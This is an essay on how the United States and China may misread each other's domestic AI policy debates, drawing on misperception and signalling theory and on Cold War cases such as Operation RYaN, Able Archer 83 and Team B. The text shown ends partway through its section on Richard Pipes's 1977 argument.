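# How the United States and China Misread Each Other's Domestic AI Policy Debates

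## How states infer intentions from each other's politics

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and officials in each country follow the other's domestic debates about it, including legislative hearings, commission reports, Party documents, newspaper commentaries, and disputes between companies and regulators. Most of these arguments are meant for a domestic audience, but foreign governments read them for evidence of what a rival intends to do. This practice is much older than AI. In 1803, when the United States wanted territory that France held on the Mississippi, some American senators threatened force. Political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* cites historical research suggesting that these threats made Napoleon more eager to negotiate the sale of Louisiana. The senators neither commanded the army nor conducted the talks,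 but Napoleon apparently took their speeches as a forecast of American policy. His inference was understandable, since countries whose legislators call for war do sometimes go to war.

A statement, report or policy dispute of this kind is a *domestic signal*, meaning one aimed mainly at an audience at home that a foreign government also observes. The foreign government studies it to infer the other state's intentions. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, described a state's intentions as the ways it feels it will act in a wide range of future contingencies. He added that these are seldom worked-out plans, and that a government may not know what it would do. This caveat matters for domestic debates because a legislature arguing over AI policy is often still forming the intention that a foreign analyst hopes to infer.

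A *misreading* is a belief about a rival's intentions that the evidence available at the time or later does not support. One form, *over-reading*, is treating a domestic signal as stronger evidence of national strategy than it is, as when an analyst takes one senator's speech for the government's plan. The other, *under-reading*, is dismissing a domestic signal that did reveal the rival's intentions, which leaves a government unprepared for something its rival had announced.

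Domestic signals are attractive partly because they seem unguarded. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo, in a roundtable that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, recall a distinction from one of Jervis's early books. Signals get their meaning from an understanding among the parties, while indices are statements or acts that observers trust because they believe them inseparable from what a state can or will do. A quarrel between two ministries looks like an index because nobody staged it for foreigners. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) discussed a historian's argument that, during the Eastern crisis of the 1870s, even the most anti-Russian minister in Disraeli's cabinet would have felt reassured if he could have read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. Jervis replied that a state that gave its rival such access could use it to deceive, so the rival would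 have no reason to believe what it read. Domestic debate has a similar weakness, because legislators and newspaper editors know that foreigners read them.

### Jervis's hypotheses on misperception

Jervis's 1968 article draws fourteen hypotheses from laboratory psychology and diplomatic history. The most basic is that decision-makers fit new information into the images they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident in the image. In one of the experiments he relied on, the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people a mix of normal playing cards and cards with the colours reversed, such as red spades. People took longer to recognize the reversed cards and at first sometimes mistook them for normal ones.

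Jervis did not call this irrational, because nobody can interpret a fact without some theory, and a statesman who revised his view of a rival after every speech would have no settled view. He pointed out that Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi move to his existing beliefs, just as Neville Chamberlain did, but Churchill's beliefs happened to be correct. Showing that an observer was already alarmed about a rival is therefore not enough to refute the observer's alarming interpretation of that rival's AI debate.

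A different kind of error arises when sender and receiver have different concerns in mind. On 27 November 1941 Washington warned General Short, at Pearl Harbor, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short, who saw sabotage as the main danger, thought it meant sabotage. Washington also wrongly believed that he had received the intercepted Japanese messages that would have made the warning's meaning clear. Sender and receiver belonged to the same army, and the gap is likely to be wider when a foreign government reads a domestic signal, because the speaker is not addressing foreign readers and has no reason to explain the background, such as a budget fight, a coming election or a rivalry between agencies.

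Jervis also proposed that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He thought this happened partly because some officials regard suspicion as their job and assuming the worst feels safe. He also argued that people who do not feel threatening find it hard to believe that anyone could feel threatened by them. Twenty years later he added that cooperative acts are often less dramatic than threatening ones. American statesmen, for example, drew few inferences from the Soviet Union's willingness to sign the Austrian State Treaty in 1955. His example of someone who could not see his own side as threatening was Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state. Before China intervened in Korea in 1950, Acheson saw no danger that it would do so as American troops moved towards its border, because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States did not threaten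 them.

The evidence that states generally overestimate each other's hostility is weaker than its reputation suggests. Jervis wrote in 1968 that there "seem to be" more cases of false alarm than of false comfort, but this was an informed impression rather than a count. He later acknowledged that scholars study conflicts more than quiet relationships and so know little about how accurately friendly states see each other. He also did not tell governments simply to correct for the bias. A government has to weigh the harm from each error by its probability, and it may reasonably decide that a needless arms race would be less harmful than trusting a state that turns out to be an enemy.

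The hypothesis most relevant to domestic politics is that actors see the behaviour of others as more centralized, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Jervis calls this the *perception of centralization* and attributes it to unfamiliarity. Officials know from daily experience that bargaining, muddle and disobedience shape their own government's policy, but they see only the finished product of a rival's. They construct a rational explanation for the rival's policy, even though they know that no such explanation would account for their own. In the late 1880s, when Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa, agents on the spot behaved provocatively. Each capital tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's conduct was official policy. Jervis also cites an example from outside diplomacy, a study in which Democrats and Republicans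 in the House of Representatives each tended to think the other party was more disciplined.

Misreadings are more likely when a government has only narrow contacts in the other country. In 1918 Allied governments wrongly concluded that Japan was preparing to act in Siberia without American consent, partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly with Foreign Minister Motono, one of the minority of Japanese leaders who wanted to do so. Anyone who learns about a country's AI policy from only one ministry, company or circle of scholars could make the same mistake.

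American observers have good reason to see China as centralized, since the Communist Party controls more of the country than any American institution controls of the United States. But they infer too much planning from individual articles and speeches. Chinese observers of Washington have a harder task in some respects, because a commission's recommendation, a company's lobbying paper and a new Commerce Department rule can all support the same policy without any coordination.

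Governments also do little to guard against being misread. Jervis observed in *Deterrence and Perception* that statesmen know other countries' intentions are hard to judge but generally believe their own are clear, especially when they do not want to expand. They therefore rarely consider how their conduct looks to an adversary. In 1907 and 1908, President Theodore Roosevelt tried to make his dispute with Japan look tense, expecting Britain to restrain the Japanese, but British officials decided that they needed to warn Washington instead.

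### The spiral model and the deterrence model

The *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, underlies many disputes over a rival's words. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates it with the British and German navies before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid coasts, stop trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a strong fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that naval superiority would let Germany conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea could bring British forces closer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German navy was an anti-British instrument, but wrote that the British often overlooked what was obvious in Berlin, that in any quarrel Britain could seize German colonies and trade.

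In the *spiral model*, conflict grows because each side exaggerates the other's hostility. One state arms or threatens out of fear, the other mistakes this for aggression and responds in kind, and two countries with modest differences can end up at war. In the *deterrence model*, conflict comes when an aggressor doubts that others will resist. Concessions convince the aggressor that pressure works, so it makes further demands, and it ignores the final warning because earlier ones were not carried out. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a 2017 MIT OpenCourseWare handout, concludes that conciliation is safer than threats if the spiral model applies, and that the reverse is true if the deterrence model applies.

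If a prominent legislator calls for a crash programme to win an unassailable lead in AI, a foreign government that thinks in terms of spirals will attribute the speech to fear. It should offer reassurance, perhaps by limiting its own programme or proposing talks about limits, because a threat would give the legislator evidence for his case. A government that thinks in terms of deterrence will attribute the same speech to ambition. It should show at once that it will match the programme, because offering restraint would suggest that the pressure had worked. If either government misjudges its rival's motive, its response will produce the danger it was meant to prevent.

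The foreign government cannot tell from the speech which response is right. Jervis argued in 1988 that the two camps really disagree about a particular state's intentions, not about theories of international politics. Those intentions are what the foreign government hoped to learn from the speech.

According to the handout, threats are safest against a state that knows it is an aggressor, because such a state assumes that others know it too and takes any concession for weakness. The handout suggests that appeasement may be safer with an aggressive state that does not see itself as aggressive and sincerely believes in its claims. Conceding is riskier when the rival is strong, when its claims are illegitimate, or when the thing conceded gives it more power to demand more. Advanced chips plausibly meet the last condition, which is one reason Americans argue so hard about selling them.

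Hostility between two states can escalate without misperception being the cause. Tension between the United States and Japan rose through the 1930s until the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Misperceptions were common, but Jervis argues that the threats mostly revealed an existing conflict of aims, since Japan would risk defeat rather than give up dominating China, and the United States would fight rather than allow that. Rising alarm over AI in Washington and Beijing could likewise come from each side misreading the other's aims or from each reading them fairly well.

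### Cheap talk and costly signals

A government that cannot tell from words alone whether a rival is frightened or ambitious might sort its evidence by what the rival gave up or risked to produce it. *Cheap talk* is a statement that any kind of government could make without giving up or risking anything. Fearon used a simple model to show why such statements can be uninformative between adversaries. State A makes a demand, and state B either accepts it or fights. A does not know how much B would suffer in a war. Before A moves, B may announce what it would fight for. If B risks nothing by making the announcement, its best choice, whatever its real resolve, is to say whatever draws the smallest demand. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement and makes the same demand it would have made without it.

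In an example adapted from Fearon's, two states, A and B, are dividing $100 and have even odds of winning it all in a war, which would cost A $20. A resolute B would lose only $5 by fighting, so war is worth 50 − 5 = $45 to it, and it will fight if offered less. An irresolute B would lose $20, so it will settle for $30. Either type will say it needs $45. If A offers $45, it keeps $55 for certain. If A offers $30, it keeps $70 when B is bluffing, but when B is not, it ends up in a war worth $30 to it. Offering $30 is therefore better for A on average whenever it puts the chance of a bluff above 62.5 per cent. As a result, a resolute B that told the truth can end up in a war even though a settlement could have left both sides better off.

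A *costly signal* is an act that a government with different intentions would be unlikely to take because of its cost. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, lists building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and creating domestic political costs that leaders will suffer if their announcement proves false. The paper sorts such acts into two types. A leader *sinks costs* by spending money up front, for instance on mobilization, and *ties hands* by making a commitment that voters or other domestic audiences will punish him for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon noted as a puzzle that the logic ruling out bluffs does not seem to apply in every real case.

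Other states can learn about leaders' intentions from domestic politics when those leaders tie their own hands. A president who stakes his re-election on keeping a technology from a rival risks losing office if he retreats. A senator who demands the same policy has not bound the president, and may benefit politically from the speech even if the government never acts on it. Foreign analysts who judge only how fierce the words are will miss this difference.

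Cheap talk can sometimes change how a state perceives an adversary's intentions, however. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) shows this in a model where a threatened state can arm, realign its alliances or strike first, as well as fight or back down. The result makes intuitive sense, since a threat that may drive the other side to arm is risky to make.

Governments have also erred badly by discounting words. On 18 July 1914 the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders knew that Russia had reason to exaggerate its resolve, so the warning hardly moved them, even though it was true. This was diplomacy, not domestic debate, but a government that sensibly discounts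 a rival's domestic speeches for the same reason will sometimes take them too lightly.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies rely on

Fearon's logic describes how a rational observer should weigh evidence. Keren Yarhi-Milo's 2013 study, *In the Eye of the Beholder*, examines how real observers weighed it, based on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports as well as interviews with former officials. The study covers three cases, which are British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and during Reagan's second term. In each case, Yarhi-Milo checked whether judgements of the adversary changed when its weapons programmes or costly actions changed, and whether officials gave those changes as their reasons.

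Civilian leaders responded to costly actions less consistently than the theory would suggest. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, still thought the Soviet Union was opportunistic after it invaded Afghanistan. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, still thought it was expansionist after Mikhail Gorbachev's costly concessions. But the invasion transformed Carter's view, and Reagan's softened as he met Gorbachev in private, because in the context of those meetings the concessions looked sincere to him. Chamberlain and several of his colleagues drew on Hitler's private assurances and their own impressions of him. Yarhi-Milo attributes this pattern to *selective attention*, in which leaders notice what matches their expectations and what is vivid, including tone of voice and mood, and neglect drier evidence that may be more reliable.

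Intelligence agencies also inferred intentions by counting weapons. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and throughout the decade they judged its willingness to fight largely from such estimates of readiness. American analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle about the Soviet Union, assuming something about its intentions to project its forces and then inferring its intentions from those projections. Yarhi-Milo found no sign that decision-makers in the two Cold War cases used these estimates to judge what Moscow wanted.

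Yarhi-Milo's study does not assess who was right. Its observers are all Western democracies, because the records of other governments are too thin, so it offers no direct evidence of how Chinese leaders read Washington. It also bears only indirectly on domestic signals. A fiery speech about AI is easy to make and memorable, and on Yarhi-Milo's account leaders may give such evidence too much weight. An agency that judges intentions by inventories would presumably count chips and data centres instead.

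### Who speaks about AI policy in the two countries

How much a domestic signal reveals depends heavily on who sent it. In the United States, Congress can pass laws and appropriate money, but any member can hold a press conference or introduce a bill, and most bills never become law. Commissions that Congress creates, such as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, investigate and make nonbinding recommendations. Federal agencies have more immediate power. The Commerce Department writes export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods abroad, here mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them, and the Defense Department sets rules for the military's own use of AI. The president can redirect both agencies and can contradict a cabinet secretary within a day. AI companies hold no public authority, but they build the systems, lobby over the rules and advise officials,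 and some gain commercially when Washington believes it is in a race.

In China the Party's central leadership sets the general line, and the State Council, the government's cabinet, issues national plans. These carry authority but are often worded broadly, and ministries and provinces fill in the details to suit themselves. Responsibilities overlap: the Cyberspace Administration regulates online services, including public-facing generative AI, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes industry. *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, and its commentaries can express the leadership's position. *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid from the same publishing group, often goes further than official policy. Scholars range from people who help draft regulations to professors with no access at all, and firms address customers, investors and regulators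 at once. Hawkish military commentators are another source, though outsiders disagree about their influence. Censors let through plenty that no leader has endorsed, but foreigners may assume that whatever appears in print is approved because censors can remove what the Party dislikes.

### Four questions, and a difficulty

Examining a suspected misreading means asking who said what to whom, how the rival interpreted it, what the speaker's government actually intended, and what happened next.

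Actual intent is the hardest to establish. Jervis warned that states' intentions "may be impossible to determine, even after the fact", even for a historian with access to all the relevant records, and in the AI cases most of the records are closed. He also separated the accuracy of a judgement from the quality of the reasoning behind it. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, understood Hitler's aims almost from the start, but Jervis doubted that he had reasoned better or had more evidence than those who disagreed with him. An analyst who thinks a rival is probably aggressive, and later learns that it was not, may still have judged the odds correctly. A hostile act that follows an alarming speech may have had other causes, and officials who had already decided on the act can use the speech as a pretext.

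A government's public statements are uncertain evidence of how it reads its rival. A government that accuses its rival of seeking domination may believe it, but it may also want to justify a budget, rally its citizens or win over third countries. Jervis noted that it is hard to separate a statesman's beliefs from those he wants others to think he holds, and that some people form beliefs to fit what they have already done. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation. Fearon finds that he did so partly because he feared losing Social Democratic support at home if Germany looked like the aggressor. An official Chinese commentary on an American report, or an American hearing on a Chinese plan, also sends a signal to a domestic audience. Private papers and testimony are better evidence of belief, and so are costly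 preparations that would make no sense unless the government believed what it was saying.

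## Soviet readings of American politics, 1981 to 1984

Ronald Reagan won the 1980 presidential election after promising to rebuild American military power and attacking the arms control treaty Jimmy Carter had signed with Moscow. Nine days after taking office, he told reporters that Soviet leaders reserved the right "to commit any crime, to lie, to cheat". Soviet officials had to decide how much they could infer from such language about what he would do.

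Reagan's most famous attack on the Soviet Union came on 8 March 1983, at the annual convention of the National Association of Evangelicals in Florida. Much of the speech was about abortion and school prayer. The passage on the Soviet Union was part of an American argument over the nuclear freeze, a proposal that both superpowers stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. Many churches supported the freeze, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution that May. Reagan wanted the evangelicals to oppose the freeze, and urged them not to ignore "the aggressive impulses of an evil empire" by blaming both sides equally. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, points out that in the same speech Reagan also called for cutting nuclear arsenals and one day eliminating them.

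On 23 March 1983, in a televised address arguing for a larger defence budget, Reagan announced the research on missile defences that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He wrote in his diary that the work might take twenty years or more. Warsaw Pact analysts feared that two accurate new American missiles, the MX and the Trident D-5, could destroy most Soviet missiles in a first strike and that SDI could then stop the few that survived. Their reasoning about what the weapons might do together was sound, but it was weaker evidence of a plan, since Carter had approved the MX in 1979 and Reagan presented missile defence as a way to stop relying on retaliation. The Soviet tendency to see a single design in these decisions fits what Jervis called the perception of centralization.

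Yuri Andropov, who had led the KGB before becoming Soviet leader in November 1982, replied to the SDI speech in *Pravda* four days later. He said it was time the Americans stopped "inventing new plans on how to unleash a nuclear war". Fischer (1997) put this line on the cover of *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study for the CIA, beside Reagan's description of the Soviet Union as the "focus of evil".

Andropov was less certain in private. In July 1981 he complained to Erich Mielke, head of the Stasi, East Germany's security service, about Reagan's "vulgar speeches", but he thought the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". He expected it to seek enough superiority to defeat the Soviet Union without fighting. Miles takes this as evidence that Andropov did not expect an attack. The National Security Archive (2018), a private research institute that publishes declassified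 documents, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same conversation, because Andropov added, "Maybe I am wrong." In January 1983 Andropov told Warsaw Pact leaders that it was difficult to distinguish blackmail from "a genuine readiness to take the final step".

### Operation RYaN

Operation RYaN, named from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", was the KGB's effort to get early warning of a Western first strike. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) traces it to 1979, before Reagan's presidency, when a KGB institute began working on ways to detect preparations for such a strike. In March 1981 Andropov, still head of the KGB, told its officers that their objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". He repeated the order in May in front of the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. He had no evidence that NATO was planning a strike, but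 the senior Soviet commanders of the time had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941.

In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent station chiefs abroad a directive with seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to find out where Western leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders and bankers were doing. They also had to watch the people and institutions that would take part in a decision to use nuclear weapons, and report at least every two weeks. Headquarters warned that an attack might be disguised as manoeuvres, and said early warning would give the Soviet Union more time to take "retaliatory measures", which the National Security Archive interprets as a pre-emptive strike.

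By 1986 the KGB and its allies had settled on 292 indicators. Some were sensible, such as the movements of the aircraft a president would use to command a nuclear war. Others included unusually full parking lots, officials leaving dinners abruptly, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. Nobody had observed a country preparing for nuclear war, so nobody knew which signs would precede one or how often the same signs appeared in peacetime.

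KGB headquarters asked its stations for signs of war preparations, and ordinary events in London or Washington, such as a blood drive or a full car park, could count as signs. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, said that officers had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. The reports alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more. Gordievsky later told his debriefers that he had never believed in the threat himself, and that some of his station's reports in the summer of 1983 might have added to the alarm.

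The KGB also wanted to assess the evidence by computer. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes a Soviet model that used 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors and calculated that Soviet power had fallen to 45 per cent of American power by 1984.

Miles argues that historians have made far too much of RYaN. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The Stasi did not begin systematic collection until 1985, and its own foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, considered the project a waste of time. This makes it unlikely that Soviet leaders would have started a war because of RYaN. But KGB officers abroad had received their orders in February 1983, regardless of how complete the computer system was. Historians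 have not found a RYaN report from November 1983, so they cannot check what Moscow received from the system during that month's NATO exercise.

### Able Archer 83

Every autumn NATO held an exercise called Able Archer to practise the procedures for ordering the use of nuclear weapons. It was mainly a command-post exercise, in which headquarters exchanged messages about an imaginary war. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany on 4 November. According to the script published by the National Security Archive (2016), NATO's commanders obtained permission for limited nuclear use on 9 November and ordered further strikes when that failed to stop the invasion.

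Reagan, Vice President George Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff stayed out of Able Archer so that Moscow would recognize it as a rehearsal. But other features were new. A British report from March 1984, quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), describes substantial changes to the procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier exercises, imaginary forces had started at general alert, but this time messages moved them there step by step from normal readiness. Able Archer concluded a larger set of manoeuvres, which had included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe.

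The Soviet response was unusually large. Some air units in East Germany and Poland were on alert from 2 November. From 4 to 10 November the Warsaw Pact suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them. Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions, many more than during previous exercises.

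Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw part of this and advised his commander not to raise the alert level of American forces. He later learned from an intercepted message that the alert of one Soviet air army had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". In 1989 he wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known this.

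### How frightened Soviet leaders were

CIA analysts were sceptical from the start. In a December 1983 paper described by the National Security Archive, they wrote that Moscow was playing up the danger of war and expected no clash in the near term. The British government was more worried. According to a State Department memorandum quoted in Unredacted's *First Page of Paramount Able Archer 83 Report Declassified by British Archive* (2014), British concerns prompted a new American review.

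The review led to the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities*, an estimate issued in May 1984. It expressed a strong belief that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. It reported no general preparation for war and no fear in Soviet diplomatic messages, and described the talk of war as mainly propaganda to discredit American policy and encourage peace movements. It did judge that the American arms build-up seriously worried the Kremlin over the longer term. It also acknowledged that American intelligence did not know how Moscow interpreted American exercises, since nobody had compared the two sides' simultaneous moves in detail.

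In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, called the 1984 estimates overconfident. Its staff had read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 people. The board had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and concluded that Washington might inadvertently have put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". It faulted analysts for assuming that Soviet leaders knew, as Americans did, that the United States would not start a war. Acheson had made a similar mistake about China in 1950. But the people the board interviewed were American and British officials, and it relied partly on Gordievsky, who had known nothing of the Soviet military alert.

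Miles used archives from the former Warsaw Pact countries and found much less fear. East German officers knew the script in advance, and wrote that the nuclear escalation served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Soviet officers monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognize a real order to fire. The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, had held an emergency session in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic business. Miles dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, the day the script turned to nuclear weapons, when a frightened government would have had the most reason to stay ready. He lists several other historians, including Vojtech Mastny, who reject the idea that the exercise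 nearly caused a war.

Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, is also closer to the sceptics. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) reprints his exchange of letters with Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, who thinks the danger may have been even greater than the evidence yet shows. Barrass accepts that many Soviet people were scared, but says that Andropov, the defence minister Dmitry Ustinov and the General Staff did not expect a first strike during the exercise. He argues that they thought a surprise attack would begin with Pershing II missiles, and none had yet arrived in West Germany.

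The two camps sometimes rely on the same witnesses. Viktor Yesin, an officer in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his unit went on combat alert while the chief of the General Staff monitored the exercise, but he also said that commanders knew it was an exercise. These statements are compatible, because a military can load its aircraft as a precaution without expecting to use them. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that Andropov, while head of the KGB, believed the Reagan administration was actively preparing for war. But according to Miles, Dobrynin also wrote that Soviet policymakers never expected a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor.

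The evidence suggests that parts of the Soviet military took NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise seriously enough to prepare nuclear weapons, and that Soviet leaders feared both growing American power and an accidental war. No available document shows that they expected an attack that week or considered striking first. Retired officers had reasons to deny that they had panicked, so their later interviews are weaker evidence than private records from 1983. Ustinov said in *Pravda* in November 1983 that NATO exercises were becoming difficult to distinguish from preparations for aggression, but his statement also served as Soviet propaganda. Andropov was ill and away from the Kremlin, and many Russian files remain closed. A CIA study in the National Security Archive's 2025 collection says it is unclear how far the scare reflected real fear and how far Soviet agencies had used it for their own ends.

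### Speeches, missiles and ships

The order of events suggests that Reagan's speeches did not cause the Soviet alarm. The KGB institute began its work before Reagan was elected, Andropov gave his order two years before the "evil empire" speech, and the directive went to stations abroad weeks before the speech. Miles found that even in 1985, Soviet experts on the United States believed a second Carter term would have produced the same policy towards Moscow, so they evidently did not see Reagan's language as the source of American strategy.

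The new missiles would have worried a Soviet leader whatever Reagan said. Andropov told the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel in January 1983 that a Pershing II could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with thirty for a missile fired from America. He did not acknowledge that the Soviet Union had already deployed its own intermediate-range missiles, the SS-20s. According to the CIA study in the 2025 collection, the Pershing II gave Moscow an additional incentive to strike first if it thought NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. SDI is harder to classify, because Reagan's speech also announced a weapons programme.

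The American navy was trying to unsettle Moscow. In April and May 1983, three carrier groups with 40 ships held an exercise in the Pacific, and navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site in the Kuril Islands. A history by America's National Security Agency says of such operations that "these actions were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did". Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Moscow dismissed air defence officers who had failed to respond to the overflight and kept units across the Soviet Far East on maximum alert through the summer. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Airlines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Kryuchkov told Mielke that the Soviets had been convinced the airliner was a reconnaissance aircraft. The earlier dismissals probably made officers more willing to fire.

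By comparison, it is hard to find a Soviet military measure prompted by a speech alone. Reagan's rhetoric probably made Soviet officials more suspicious of American missiles and ships, and it gave Soviet propagandists good material. The American analysts of 1984 thought it quite possible that official propaganda had in turn created "an atmosphere of anxiety" in the Soviet military and security services.

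### The speech of January 1984

On 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. On 16 January 1984 he gave a televised speech that stressed the two countries' common interest in avoiding war and called for more dialogue. The Soviet press dismissed it as propaganda, and Andropov replied that Moscow wanted practical deeds.

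The Soviet reaction was reasonable given the available evidence. Reagan faced an election in ten months, and many voters worried that he might start a war. He gave up no weapons in the speech, and Pershing II missiles were arriving in West Germany. In Fearon's terms, the speech was cheap talk, since a president with aggressive plans and an election to win could have given the same one.

Reagan probably meant it, however, since he had no reason to mislead Moscow in his diary. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled in 1988 that Reagan had long planned to build up American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second. This evidence suggests that Moscow gave the speech too little weight.

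Reagan had similar trouble interpreting Soviet statements. McFarlane recalled him saying that the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending to be afraid to intimidate the United States, and that Washington should ignore them in either case. After seeing more intelligence on the war scare, he took the fear more seriously. The National Security Archive (2013) quotes him as concluding that maybe the Soviets were "scared of us & think we are a threat" and saying that he wanted to explore this with them face to face. He first met a Soviet leader as president at the November 1985 Geneva summit with Mikhail Gorbachev.

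## American readings of Soviet and Russian military writing

Reagan's question about whether Soviet leaders were frightened or pretending had divided American intelligence well before he took office. Every year the CIA and other intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. In the early 1970s these estimates generally described a cautious Soviet Union that wanted enough weapons to deter an attack. Critics objected that the CIA was ignoring what Soviet officers wrote to one another about how to win a nuclear war.

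In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed that outside experts examine the CIA's data and draw their own conclusions. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in June 1976. Bush commissioned three outside groups to study Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The name Team B usually refers to the third group, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

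### Team B's mandate and method

Team B's report, which the CIA later released as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), opens with the team's assignment, which was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the official estimates suggested, and if so, to explain what had gone wrong with the estimates. Pipes chose most of the members, with the CIA's approval, from analysts known for a darker view of Moscow than the consensus. They included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Daniel Graham, who had recently retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The team had at most twelve weeks, which it admitted was too short. The report argued one side, as the CIA had intended, and treating it as a balanced estimate was a misuse of it.

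Team B mainly accused CIA analysts of *mirror-imaging*, or assuming that Soviet leaders had the motives Americans would have in their place. Many American strategists accepted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side can safely attack because the other would keep enough weapons to destroy it in return. The CIA relied on satellites and intercepts, which could show what Moscow was building but not why. In Team B's view, analysts filled the gap with American assumptions. The warning was fair, and the advisory board's 1990 review criticized analysts for a similar habit. But in that case the habit had led analysts to miss Soviet fear, not the ambition Team B thought they were missing.

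Team B used Soviet history and doctrinal writing to work out what Moscow wanted. It complained that most intelligence analysts treated Soviet pronouncements like American campaign speeches. It argued that Communist rulers cannot tell their own people things "significantly different from what they actually mean" without confusing the officials who must carry out policy. When Soviet officials told Westerners in private that nuclear war would ruin both sides, the team assumed they were trying to influence foreign opinion. Because the team took aggressive articles as evidence of intent and private reassurances as evidence of deception, hardly any Soviet statement could have changed its mind.

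Team B also read too much into some texts. It cited a Soviet general's statement that military strategy "proceeds from policy, is determined by policy" as evidence that Moscow saw nuclear weapons as one more tool of coercion. But the general was only explaining that soldiers serve political leaders, and an American officer could have written the same sentence. It doesn't show what the political leaders wanted.

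Team B concluded that Soviet leaders thought offensively, sought global hegemony and seemed to have decided that "nuclear war could be fought and won". It warned that the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983. It did not claim that Moscow was planning an attack, and it accepted that Soviet leaders preferred to avoid general nuclear war.

### Pipes's argument of 1977

Pipes took the case to the public in July 1977 with an article in the magazine *Commentary*, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". He held that Soviet leaders rejected the idea of mutual suicide and believed that the country with better preparation and strategy "could win and emerge a viable society".

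Pipes (1986) laid out the reasoning behind this in *Team B*. Because censors checked every Soviet military publication, the journals "always speak with an official voice". Strategists writing in them called nuclear weapons the key to victory and argued that missiles made it possible to decide a war at once with a pre-emptive strike. Soviet forces also seemed to fit the writing, since Moscow was deploying large, accurate missiles and investing in civil defence, which made little sense if it accepted that both countries would remain vulnerable.

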